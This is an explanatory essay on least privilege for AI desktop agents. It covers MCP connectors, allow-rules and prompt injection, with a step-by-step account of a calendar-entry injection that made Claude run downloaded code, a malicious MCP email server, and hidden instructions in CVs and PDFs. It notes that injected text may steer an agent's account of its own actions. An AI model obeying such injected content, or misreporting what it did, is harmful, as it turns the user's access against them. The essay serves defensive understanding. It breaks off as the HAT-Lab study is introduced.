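# Least privilege for AI desktop agents: connectors, local tools and the limits of user vigilance

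## How a desktop agent gets its powers and how text can misuse them

An AI desktop agent runs from an app on the user's computer and carries out tasks by calling tools as well as answering in text. It is built on a large language model, which produces text by predicting what comes next. Its tools let it search a mailbox, move a meeting, edit a spreadsheet or run a command. Some tools are connectors, which link the agent to an online account such as mail, calendar or file storage. Others are local tools, which are programs on the user's machine. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex are well-known desktop agents.

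In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Rafael Granados (2026) of the Agentic AI Foundation explains that a model without tools suggests steps and leaves the user to open the calendar, find the document and send the email. The model cannot see the results, so it guesses at them. Tools let it take these steps itself and see what happens. They also let bad text lead to harmful actions, and strangers write much of the text an agent reads. The classic precaution in computer security is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. Applying that rule to an agent requires some knowledge of how the agent works.

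### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types: "Find the date my landlord proposed for the boiler inspection and put it in my calendar."

The agent probably reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) calls it the de facto standard for this purpose. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the app on the user's computer is the host, and a program that offers tools is an MCP server, which may run on the same computer or on a company's machines elsewhere. The host opens one connection, called a client, to each server.

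Before any tool can run, the host requests a list of tools from each server. The list gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. The host merges these lists into a single registry for the model. When the boiler request arrives, the conversation may therefore already contain descriptions of tools for searching mail, sending mail, creating calendar entries, deleting files and running commands.

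The model's first output is a structured request to search the mailbox for "boiler inspection". The host intercepts the request, routes it to the mail server and adds the result, the landlord's email, to the conversation. The model then runs again with the user's request, the tool descriptions and the email as input, and uses all of them to produce the next call, which creates the calendar entry. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes this loop under its usual name, ReAct, for "reason and act". The model writes a thought about what to do, makes a call, observes the result and feeds it into the next thought.

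A programmer fixes the order of operations in an ordinary program beforehand, but a desktop agent's order of operations depends on the text that has accumulated in the conversation. The landlord wrote some of that text, and the servers' developers wrote the tool descriptions in it. A server's list of tools can change during a conversation, and a host that has subscribed to such changes will fetch the new list.

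MCP itself puts few limits on any of this. In the current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), tools are "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them automatically. It also says that there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can deny a call, wording that dates from the first edition, Model Context Protocol (2024). In technical standards, a capitalised SHOULD is a strong recommendation that implementers may set aside for good reason, whereas MUST is binding. The previous edition, Model Context Protocol (2025), states that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, and it leaves consent and access control to application developers. What an agent can do to its user therefore depends on the app and on the access each tool has.

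### Three sources of authority

That access comes from three places, and a user who wants to reduce it has to look in all of them.

When the user connects an online account such as a mailbox, the service issues an access token, a string of characters that the connector sends with each request. Every token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as "read calendar". The service checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the request, but it cannot tell whether the user or a sentence in someone else's email prompted the request.

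Local tools get their powers from the operating system. A local MCP server is a program that the host starts on the user's machine, and common desktop systems give it the rights of whoever is logged in. Unless a sandbox confines it, it can open any file the user can open. Gaire and colleagues describe this as "shell-level privileges", roughly the powers of a person typing commands at the keyboard. They also relay a warning that people use the term "MCP server" for both local programs and remote services, and so misjudge what a particular one can reach. A weather service on a remote machine receives the name of a town, while the same service installed as a local program may also be able to read the folder with the user's tax returns.

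Stored allow-rules are the third source of the agent's powers. An allow-rule is a setting that lets a class of actions run without an approval prompt, the dialogue in which the user permits or refuses a single action. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the Claude chatbot offers three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Choosing "Always allow" considerably increases the agent's practical power because the user no longer gets a chance to refuse each action, although the token and the operating-system rights stay the same.

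Such permissions can also last beyond the task they were granted for. Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw permission inside Claude Cowork once a user had let it read or delete files in a folder. A new session started without the permission, but an older session reopened from the history still had it. As far as they could determine, users could end the access permanently only through the operating system's features or by uninstalling the app.

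When an agent has a mail token that permits sending and an allow-rule for sending, only the model's choice of the next call can stop a piece of text from causing an outgoing message.

### Prompt injection

Text can steer that choice through prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions in untrusted content as if they came from the user. Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that someone other than the user could have written or altered, such as web pages, PDFs, emails and calendar invitations. An attacker can do this without a password or access to the computer, as long as they can put text where the agent will read it.

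One early example in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) is an AI email assistant that receives a message addressed to the assistant itself, telling it to forward mail. Schneier, a security technologist, groups this with older attacks that get a computer to mistake data for commands. In SQL injection, for instance, an attacker types database code into a web form, and a carelessly written site runs it.

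Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as code. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. The model receives the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words, not access tokens) and computes a likely continuation. Chat software marks where the user's message ends and a tool's result begins, but the markers are part of the same sequence. Training gives the model a tendency to follow them, but no separate mechanism enforces this.

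The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, because inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", as reported in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* lists several partial remedies available to developers: software that detects injection attempts, training that gives instructions priority over instruction-like data, and ways of highlighting to the model which text is data. The agency objects that all of these overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. They are worth having because they can make successful attacks rarer, but they don't create a boundary that reliably stops them.

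Ordinary use makes the problem harder because users sometimes want the agent to take instructions from a file, as when they ask it to work through a checklist in a shared document. The same text can be legitimate or an attack, depending on who edited the file and what the user meant, and the agent cannot determine either from the text alone.

The danger recurs at every turn of the ReAct loop. Del Rosario and colleagues point out that the agent generates each new thought from the latest tool result, so one tainted result can redirect everything after it. If the landlord's email contained an instruction to find and forward bank statements, the agent would already have the tools to do so in its registry.

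### The confused deputy

Security engineers saw a simpler version of this failure long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. It was stored in a system directory named SYSX. Customers could name a file for the compiler to write debugging output to. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff had given it permission to write in that directory. The company's billing records were in SYSX too. One day a customer who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to write there, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the output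 overwrite the billing records.

According to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own permission for SYSX and the customer's permissions, but had no way to specify which to use for each file. This made it a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority can misuse.

Hardy also considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse names inside SYSX, but someone might legitimately want output there. It could refuse only the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the list would need constant upkeep. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they took fourteen logical operators. He preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that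 both identify an object and authorise its use. The customer would hand over a ticket for the output file instead of a name, and a customer with no ticket for the billing file could not have made the compiler write to it.

A desktop agent fits the description closely. It holds the user's tokens and file rights, and a stranger who has neither supplies text that influences how it uses them. The NCSC recommends thinking of prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". Michael and Roesner cite a similar case outside the desktop, a June 2026 report by the journalist Brian Krebs that hackers used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts.

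An agent differs from Hardy's compiler in a way that affects the choice of remedy. The compiler's statistics and debugging text were always distinct outputs, so a separate capability for each could keep them apart. An agent chooses its tool and target from text that mixes the user's words with everyone else's. If it holds one capability for the calendar and another for the bank statements, injected text may still get it to use the wrong one. Capabilities therefore protect the user mainly by limiting what the agent can access at all.

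### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave least privilege its standard statement in their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They held that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from accident or error. Least privilege is one of the paper's eight design principles, and three of the others bear directly on agents.

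- **Fail-safe defaults.** Access should rest on explicit permission, so that the system refuses whatever nobody has granted. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency. For an agent it means that a newly installed tool starts out blocked.
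- **Complete mediation.** The system should check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An allow-rule is a remembered check of exactly this kind.
- **Psychological acceptability.** The interface should be easy enough that people apply the protection correctly as a matter of routine. Michael and Roesner note that users often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them, so a strict scheme that tires people out can end up looser than a milder one.

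Least privilege suits a program with one job. A calculator's developer can decide before anyone installs it that it needs no network connection. A desktop agent's job changes with each request, and a user might ask it to read an invoice and, minutes later, to delete duplicate photographs. Anyone who sets its permissions in advance must either grant narrow access, so that the agent has to stop and ask for more, or grant broad access and let it run. Broad standing access is more convenient, but it means the agent always holds the access for every task the user might give it, even though scheduling a boiler inspection needs only the ability to read mail and create one calendar entry.

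Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the agent, at each step of a plan, only the tool it needs for that step. If the plan is to add up a cost and then email the total, the email tool should be unavailable while the calculator is running, so that injected text cannot make the agent send anything at that stage. This approach requires a plan made in advance. If the next step depends on the contents of an email, a person or a program must decide partway through the task what further access to grant.

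The user's own preferences complicate that decision. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that blocks passport details from every website except those of recognised airlines. The rule is too strict for someone booking through a specialist travel agency and too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number. Of the 21 research systems they surveyed, five predict the right permissions from context, usually including the user's request, instead of using explicit settings. This saves the user some work, but the predictions are sometimes wrong. None of the 21 fully combined low user effort with formally grounded rules and enforcement by predictable, non-AI code.

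### Attackers and mistakes

Permissions have to limit the harm from both an attacker's instructions and the agent's own errors, such as misreading a request, inventing a parameter or deleting the wrong folder. Gaire and colleagues separate adversarial threats from what they call epistemic hazards, and show how each can lead to the other. A planted document can cause a model to wrongly treat the deletion of a database as authorised. A model that gets a tool's parameters wrong can expose private data in a public log with no attacker present. Of the fifteen permission systems in Michael and Roesner's survey that state what they defend against, ten assume a well-meaning but fallible agent that may suffer prompt injection, make things up, or both.

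A low average failure rate is much less reassuring for injected instructions than for an agent's own mistakes. An agent that picks the wrong file once in a thousand tries may be tolerable, because its errors fall more or less at random and many do little harm. But an attacker who can send a thousand emails will look for the one wording that works and then reuse it on other people. The two problems also need different defences, since a detector for injected instructions doesn't prevent accidental misreadings, and a model that makes fewer mistakes may still follow a well-written injected instruction.

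Limiting an agent's access reduces the harm that either a stranger's text or the model's own error can cause. If the calendar token is read-only, the agent cannot use it to delete the user's appointments in either case. But a read-only token does not prevent leaks, because the agent can still see everything in the calendar, and if another tool can send messages, the contents can leave the machine. The user cannot recall a sent email the way they can restore a deleted file from a backup.

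## Desktop extensions and the calendar-entry case

Many of an agent's local tools come in installable packages called desktop extensions. In February 2026, security researchers reported that a calendar entry written by an outsider could lead Claude to run code through such an extension. Anthropic did not dispute how the attack worked but disagreed with the researchers about who had to prevent it.

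### What an extension contains and what it can reach

A desktop extension is a ZIP archive that holds a local MCP server, the libraries the server needs, and a manifest.json file that describes the package (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Anthropic created the format for its own app and called it DXT. The format now belongs to the MCP project and is called MCPB, for MCP Bundles. Classmethod's *I tried packaging my self-made MCP server as a .mcpb file* dates the original announcement to June 2025 and the renaming to September 2025.

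Anthropic introduced the format because local servers were hard to install. Users needed developer tools, had to edit configuration files by hand and often got stuck on conflicts between software versions. With a bundle, they download one file, double-click it and click "Install". According to Anthropic's *Build a desktop extension with MCPB*, a screen then opens where the user reviews the extension's details and permissions, fills in any required settings and grants the permissions.

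The extension's developer writes the manifest, which supplies the description and the list of settings, which might include a password for an online service or the folders the server may use. Claude Desktop passes these settings to the server when it starts, and the server's own code must keep it inside the chosen folders. If that code is badly written or malicious, the server can access other files, and only a restriction enforced outside the package would stop it.

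These packages install with one click, like browser extensions, but have much broader rights. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, from a company that sells browser security, points out that a Chrome extension runs inside the browser's sandbox and has no direct access to the system. A Claude extension runs without a sandbox and can read arbitrary files, execute commands, use stored credentials and change operating-system settings. LayerX calls this "full system privileges", which is slightly too strong. Geordie AI's *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability*, from another security vendor, notes that an extension has only the user's own rights, like any local server. On a home computer the distinction may make little difference to the victim, since those rights usually cover the browser's saved logins.

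It is unclear whether Anthropic ever promised a sandbox. Briefly's *Claude add-on turns Google Calendar into malware courier*, an aggregator's summary of a news story, describes the extensions as marketed as sandboxed and quotes an objection that any container around them falls well short of a real sandbox. In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed secure storage for sensitive data, automatic updates and a way to audit installed extensions as safeguards for users, but did not mention a sandbox.

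### How a calendar entry ran code

LayerX researchers gave Claude access to Google Calendar and to Desktop Commander, an extension that can run commands. They asked Claude to check the latest events and then "take care of it". One event contained instructions to fetch code from the internet and run it, and Claude followed them. LayerX reports that the instructions were neither hidden nor disguised, and that no confirmation prompt appeared.

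Several permissions were in force along the way:

1. The user had turned on the calendar connector, which is off by default, and signed in to Google. Google issued a token that let the agent read events.
2. The user had separately installed Desktop Commander, which does not come with the app. It ran with the rights of the user's account. According to Anthropic, the user must also have permitted it to run without prompts, which amounts to an allow-rule.
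3. An outsider put an event in the calendar, for example by sending an invitation. The outsider needed no permission from Claude Desktop, only a way past the calendar's own rules about who may add events.
4. The user asked Claude to deal with the events. The request was vague and did not mention running code.
5. The connector fetched the events. Its token covered reading, so Google returned the outsider's text with everything else.
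6. The model treated that text as part of the job and chose Desktop Commander to carry it out. No permission applied here, because the app had no rule about whether calendar text could lead to a local command.
7. The allow-rule let the command through, and the operating system ran it as it would any other program the user had started.

Every existing check gave the correct result. Google confirmed that the token could read events, and the operating system confirmed that the user's account could run programs. The failure came at the sixth step, where an outsider used both permissions without holding either. Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file in much the same way.

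LayerX claimed that the flaw affected more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions, and rated it 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's usual severity scale. Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, told Infosecurity Magazine that he had assigned the score himself, using versions 3.0 and 4.0 of the scale (*New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*). LayerX did not explain how it counted the users. Even if 10,000 people had installed extensions, fewer would be at risk, because the attack needs a calendar connector, a tool that runs commands and an allow-rule on the same machine.

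### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the attacks and conditions the product is designed to withstand. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company described Claude Desktop's MCP integration as a local development tool that operates in the user's own environment. Users choose which servers to run and what permissions to give them. The attack required someone to have installed the tools intentionally and "granted permission to run them without prompts". Anthropic recommended the same caution with MCP servers as with any other third-party software. In a statement to Security Boulevard, reported in *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar*, a spokesperson added that the user's configuration and the system's existing controls define the security boundary.

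This is a serious argument. Geordie AI confirms that Claude Desktop cannot run code as first installed. Users who add a tool for running commands want the agent to run them, and those who turn off the tool's prompts have decided not to inspect the commands. Programmers accept similar risks when they install code editor extensions, and few would blame the editor's maker if an extension ran a program.

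It is also hard to say what Anthropic should have changed. Geordie AI considers three possible fixes. Preventing the agent from choosing one tool after another would remove much of its usefulness. Separating the privileges of different tools would break legitimate tasks in which the agent has to act on outside information, such as adding a supplier's invoice to a spreadsheet. The third fix, reliable detection of prompt injection, doesn't exist. Roy Ben Alta, chief executive of the AI vendor Oakie.ai, makes a similar point in CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026). He argues that autonomous agents are meant to chain actions together, so the remedy lies in how organisations deploy them.

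Anthropic's "local development tool" description is harder to accept, because the company promoted extensions to a much wider public. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said that local servers had been largely inaccessible to non-technical users and that it would make them "accessible to everyone—not just developers". It advertised its built-in directory as requiring "no searching GitHub or vetting code". A customer who believed this would have had little reason to install extensions with the caution Anthropic later recommended.

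Critics also questioned whether the danger was unavoidable. Rock Lambros, chief executive of the security firm RockCyber, told CSO Online that Anthropic had already built sandboxing for Claude Code, its programming agent, and then shipped desktop extensions without it. The company's *Release notes* (2026) support his point, since they announced on 12 January, four weeks before LayerX published, that Claude Cowork ran in an isolated virtual machine. Isolation would not have stopped the model from misreading the event, but it could have kept the resulting code away from most of the user's files.

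Paz also claimed that competing products were safer. He told CSO Online that he had compared Claude's extensions with Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, and that the other three asked permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction. This would be damaging to Claude's extensions if it held with equivalent settings on every product, but the article gives no test conditions. The settings matter because a product that asks before each action will behave differently once its user has turned those prompts off.

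### "Zero-click" and the meaning of consent

Security researchers usually call an attack "zero-click" when the victim does nothing, as when an incoming message takes over a phone whose owner never opens it. LayerX used the term and wrote that the attack needed no user interaction, although its demonstration began with the user typing a request. Geordie AI contrasts the case with Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging library that also scored 10. An attacker could exploit Log4Shell by sending a request to a server, with no human action on the other side. Geordie AI put the Claude flaw between 7.6 and 8.0 after accounting for the required configuration and the user's prompt, which is still a high score.

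The "zero-click" label fits the attack once those conditions exist. The victim never opens the event, follows a link or approves a download. The attacker can plant the entry and wait for the user to ask the assistant to sort out the calendar, which is an ordinary request. But the label gives the wrong impression of how many people are exposed, because users become vulnerable mostly through what they do earlier, when they connect the tools and create the allow-rule.

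The user's consent at that earlier stage is less clear than either company suggests. Put plainly, one setting was "Claude may read my calendar", which is reasonable to accept. Another was "Claude may run commands on my computer without asking", which is riskier, though a confident user might accept it too. Together they meant "anyone who can add an event to my calendar may be able to run commands on my computer". Hardly anyone would accept that, and the user never saw it stated that way on an installation screen.

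Anthropic is right that a general allow-rule for commands covers every command, however bad the agent's reason for choosing it. But consenting to an assistant's mistakes is different from consenting to a stranger's instructions, and a user who thinks of the assistant as working only for them may not realise that the same setting permits both. Separate consent to two tools therefore does not adequately cover their combination. According to Geordie AI, the design problem is that no boundary separates the two permissions, so outside data that enters under the Google token can directly drive actions under the local account's rights without fresh authorisation.

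The problem gets worse as the user adds tools. With n tools there are n installation decisions but n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact, so ten tools make 45 pairs. The order of installation matters too. Letting commands run freely may be sensible while the agent has no outside sources, but connecting a calendar six months later changes the risk of that earlier choice. The user will not see a warning about this change if the app asks only about the calendar.

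### Dividing the responsibility

Paz responded to the dispute by calling for a shared-responsibility model. He complained to Infosecurity Magazine that AI tools need deep access to sensitive data to be useful, while their makers don't consider themselves responsible when someone compromises that data. Cloud computing companies have long published such models. Typically the provider secures its buildings, machines and underlying software, and the customer looks after accounts, data and settings. Paz wanted it to be similarly clear who is responsible for each layer of an AI tool, but he did not propose a particular split.

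Other specialists disagreed about how much Anthropic was to blame. Steven Eric Fisher, a former director of cybersecurity at Walmart, told CSO Online that no AI company could fix what nobody had properly defined, and that without a common standard it could only improvise its own scheme of rights. Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC rejected the idea that such flaws were unavoidable in autonomous agents. He thought a young software company was moving into an area whose implications it didn't understand, but he also expected customers to protect themselves from such mistakes.

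A workable division of responsibility would follow what each party can control. The user decides which extensions to install and whether to leave prompts on. An extension's developer controls its code. Only the agent's maker can control what happens between one tool's output and the next tool's input, or warn the user that a new connector has made an existing allow-rule more dangerous. Geordie AI, which is generally sympathetic to Anthropic's position, concedes that users get too little help seeing which combinations create risk. It is difficult to hold users responsible for a combination the app never shows them.

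The argument came up again over MCP itself. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, researchers at OX Security found that a design choice in the official MCP software let attackers run code on vulnerable systems. They estimated that up to 200,000 server instances were exposed. Anthropic declined to patch the protocol and called the behaviour "expected".

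### What has changed since February 2026

Anthropic's release notes up to 12 November 2026 list no sandbox for desktop extensions, but they do list new controls for large customers. In May, Enterprise administrators became able to choose which connectors, and which tools on them, each role may use. In August, Anthropic added a beta service that scans third-party skills and plugins for malicious content. Further Enterprise security features followed in November. None of these separates a home user's calendar from a tool that runs commands.

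LayerX's report remains online under a new owner, Akamai, and still includes Paz's statement that the flaw appears unfixed "at the time of writing". Akamai labels the page as a previously published post, so the statement is weak evidence that the current product still has the flaw.

Anthropic's developer guide now calls bundles the "secondary distribution path" and advises developers who want to be listed in the directory to build remote servers. Because remote servers have no automatic access to the user's disk, this should reduce the number of extensions with local rights they don't need. It helps less for people who want an agent to run local commands, because they still need a local tool.

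### Checks at installation

Somebody should examine an extension before it gets the user's rights. Anthropic labels the tools in its directory "Anthropic-reviewed", and promised in its launch announcement to review them for quality and security. But users can bypass the directory and install a bundle from anywhere by double-clicking it. Geordie AI warns that people may assume extensions distributed through a marketplace were vetted more than they were.

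A digital signature lets the computer confirm that a package came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. Anthropic's *Getting started with Model Context Protocol (MCP) on Claude for Desktop* lists a Windows policy setting that administrators can use to require signed extensions. Requiring signatures would expose a package that falsely claimed to come from a known company, provided the computer checked for that company's key. A signature cannot show that the code is safe, because a dishonest developer can sign it too.

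Organisations on Team and Enterprise plans can restrict the choice further with a list of approved extensions, described in Anthropic's *Enabling and using the desktop extension allowlist*. The list is off by default, and until an owner turns it on, members can install anything in the registry. Turning it on deletes all existing extensions from members' apps and prevents members from installing bundles by hand. Once on, it is a good example of fail-safe defaults, but an organisation has to know that it exists. Anthropic warns that the list does not protect against people changing an extension's files after installation.

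### The email server that turned malicious

Approval before installation can also go out of date, as happened with postmark-mcp. This package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, let AI assistants send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. Koi Security, which discovered the attack, found that the package had worked properly for 15 versions and that developers had recommended it to colleagues. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the package was a copy of Postmark's genuine library until version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to the developer. Researchers described it as the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

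Estimates of the package's reach differ. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* gives 1,500 downloads a week, while Paubox, an email-security vendor, gives 1,643 in total before the package disappeared from npm. The two figures are hard to reconcile for a package with 16 releases, unless most of the downloads came in its last days. Automated systems also download npm packages, so neither figure gives the number of victims.

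The same thing could happen to a desktop extension, although this package was not one. A reviewer who examined the fifteenth version would have found nothing wrong. The developer might also have passed a background check, since Koi Security's researchers found that he or she was a real person with an established reputation. Anthropic updates extensions from its directory automatically by default. Automatic updates usually improve security by delivering repairs quickly, but they would deliver a malicious version just as quickly if it got through review.

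Version pinning deals with this by keeping the user on an exact release until someone approves another. A secure form also records a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the package's contents, so that nobody can substitute different code under the same version number. Anthropic offers something close to this for plugins in one edition of Claude Desktop, which administrators configure. According to Anthropic's *MCP, plugins, skills, and hooks*, administrators can tie a plugin catalogue to a specific revision. If they host the catalogue over the web, the app checks each archive's hash before unpacking it and installs nothing from that batch if a check fails. With pinning, someone has to review new versions promptly, or users will go without important fixes.

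Pinning works for code on the user's computer but not for a remote server, because the developer can change the server's code at any time without sending the user an update. The app could still store each tool's name, description and accepted inputs at the time of approval, compare them with later versions, and ask for consent again if they change. That would catch a calendar reader that acquired a "delete" tool. It would probably have missed postmark-mcp, because a tool can still be listed as "send email" after its code starts adding another recipient. Anthropic's move towards remote servers therefore removes the server's access to the user's files, but also means the user can no longer pin its code.

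### Attested admission

In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, Metere (2026) proposes a more formal way of deciding which servers an agent may use. Metere works for Enclawed, which sells a security-hardened agent, and the idea came from trying to connect that agent safely to Google's mail, calendar and file servers. He objects that the typical host exposes every tool a server lists to the agent, so a user who wants help searching email may also give the agent a tool for deleting it.

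Under the proposal, a server publishes a small signed document stating its identity, its publisher and the sensitivity of the data it is cleared to handle. Before using the server, the host checks that it trusts the signing key, that the key has not expired and that the key's owner has authority to vouch for that level. It then verifies the signature and checks that the server's clearance ranks at least as high as the level the task requires. On the default scale, "internal" has rank 1 and "confidential" rank 2, so the host would refuse to use a server cleared only for internal data on a confidential task. The document can also name the web addresses where it is valid, so that an impostor cannot use a copy at another address.

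Even after admitting a server, the host allows only the tools on a closed list for that server, perhaps mail search and draft creation, and refuses every other call before anything reaches the network. It repeats the checks at each call, so new tools stay blocked even if the server starts advertising them mid-conversation. A failed server check blocks the connection in the stricter of Enclawed's two editions and produces a warning in the open edition.

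Metere tested the system by having a language model invent ways round it. The host refused all 27,025 distinct misspellings, disguises and other variations on tool names, and all 14,378 forged documents. These totals are less impressive than they sound, because the host accepts a tool only if its name exactly matches one on the list, and the model had no trusted key with which to sign a forgery. A correct program should therefore refuse every attempt, and the results are good evidence that Enclawed implements those rules properly. A smaller set of hand-written tests was arguably more useful, because it exposed a weakness, since fixed, in how an earlier version tied documents to web addresses. Metere's own company ran all the tests.

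Enclawed also depends on publishers adopting it, and Google publishes no such document for its servers. In the example that inspired the system, Enclawed therefore relies on the signed manifest of its own connecting software. The tool list still limits what the agent can do, but Google has not attested to anything. The document also contains no hash of the server's code, so a publisher could change the program without invalidating the signature. Metere leaves revoking individual documents for future work.

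He states that his system cannot prevent harmful actions by an approved server if they occur within the tools it is permitted to offer. If postmark-mcp had been on the approved list, its email tool would have passed every check while sending copies of emails to the developer. A closer review of the code might have caught this, because the code itself was malicious.

Reviewers would have found nothing comparable in the LayerX case. Google's calendar returned a real event, and Desktop Commander ran a command, which is what people install it to do. Reading every line of both programs, verifying their signatures and pinning their versions would not have prevented the attack. For users who cannot isolate the app, Geordie AI recommends disconnecting tools that run commands whenever the agent is using outside data, or disconnecting the outside data when the agent needs to run commands.

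## Why checking senders and contents is a weak safeguard

Reviewing an extension's code doesn't stop hostile text that arrives later through a legitimate mailbox or calendar. Something has to catch it while the agent works, and vendors ask users to help. Their advice resembles what employers have told staff about email for years: deal with sources you trust, look closely at what they send, and report anything that seems wrong. Researchers have tested how well people do this in trials with more than 34,000 employees, and more recently with a few hundred people using sabotaged agents.

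### The advice users get

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* tells users of the desktop agent to allow internet access only to sites they trust, to use only verified extensions, and to "Monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection." Anthropic also tells people who use Claude in a browser to avoid sites with content from unknown users and to "Stay alert for suspicious behavior". Email security has a long tradition of such advice. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues mention that their own institution urges everyone to "Be a Human Firewall".

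Anthropic itself trains the model to refuse injected instructions and scans untrusted content before the model reads it. Much of the advice on its help page is about least privilege, such as keeping financial documents out of reach and giving the agent its own working folder. Anthropic also acknowledges how little a watching user can do. It doesn't expect users to validate every command, warns that a hijacked agent could act "before you notice", and points out that scheduled tasks run while nobody is watching. Even so, it tells users that they "remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude".

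On the day Claude Cowork launched, programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, "I do not think it is fair to tell regular non-programmer users" to watch for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection. The sentence he objected to is still on the help page. He did credit Anthropic with being honest that it could not guarantee to stop every attack.

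Willison's first session shows why the advice is hard to follow. He asked Claude which of his unpublished blog drafts were closest to ready. Claude ran a file-search command, found 46 drafts and made 44 web searches to see which he had already published. Willison guessed from a folder path in the command that Claude was working in a container closed off from the rest of his disk. Someone who had never used a command line would have had little basis for telling that command from a harmful one.

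Anthropic's examples of warning signs are easier to apply. They include the agent opening files or websites the user didn't mention, and a task growing beyond the request. But agents often do these things legitimately. A request to plan a weekend away may take the agent to twenty sites the user never named. A harmful action also doesn't have to involve a strange address. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the agent uploaded the user's files to Anthropic's own address.

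### Where the checks fail

Checking the sender shows at best who sent a message, but someone else may have written its contents. In the boiler example, suppose the landlord forwards a quotation from a heating firm. The landlord's address is genuine and the user has good reason to trust it, but the agent also reads the firm's text and anything quoted beneath it. If a criminal has taken over the landlord's account, hostile messages will come from the right address, perhaps in the middle of a real conversation. A shared document may have a dozen editors besides the person who sent the link.

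Some attackers don't need to impersonate anyone. For example, a job applicant can hide instructions for the employer's AI in a CV. The applicant is who they claim to be, and the employer asked for the file.

Reading the contents has different weaknesses. An attacker can hide instructions in white text on a white background, or in a PDF layer that never appears on screen, and software that extracts the text for the agent will still pick them up. Visible instructions can look like ordinary work. A bookkeeper and a thief could use identical wording to ask for a copy of last year's accounts. In LayerX's calendar demonstration, the instructions were visible to anyone who opened the event.

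The user may not open a hostile message at all, because people often ask an agent to read their messages for them. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Superhuman, an email app with an AI assistant, in which a request to summarise recent mail triggered a prompt injection. In such cases, the agent has already read the hostile message and may have acted on it before the user sees anything.

The user then usually sees the agent's summary, which the model writes from the same conversation that contains the injected text. An attacker who can steer the agent's actions may therefore also be able to steer how it describes them. A careful user could check the summary against every original, but this would remove most of the benefit of delegating the task.

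Users are more likely to stop an attack when the hostile text is visible and they are watching the screen. *VPI-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots, assumes that users leave the agent unsupervised, but acknowledges that in practice they may see a malicious email or pop-up and intervene. It proposes research into hiding such prompts from people while keeping them readable to agents, and real attackers have good reason to look for ways to do the same.

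### The HAT-Lab experiment

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how often people notice that an attacker has turned their agent against them. They built HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), which gives participants an agent and realistic materials such as a working email client, CVs and a code repository. They recruited 329 people through Prolific, a paid research study website, and kept 303 after excluding those who rushed, ignored instructions or gave poor answers.

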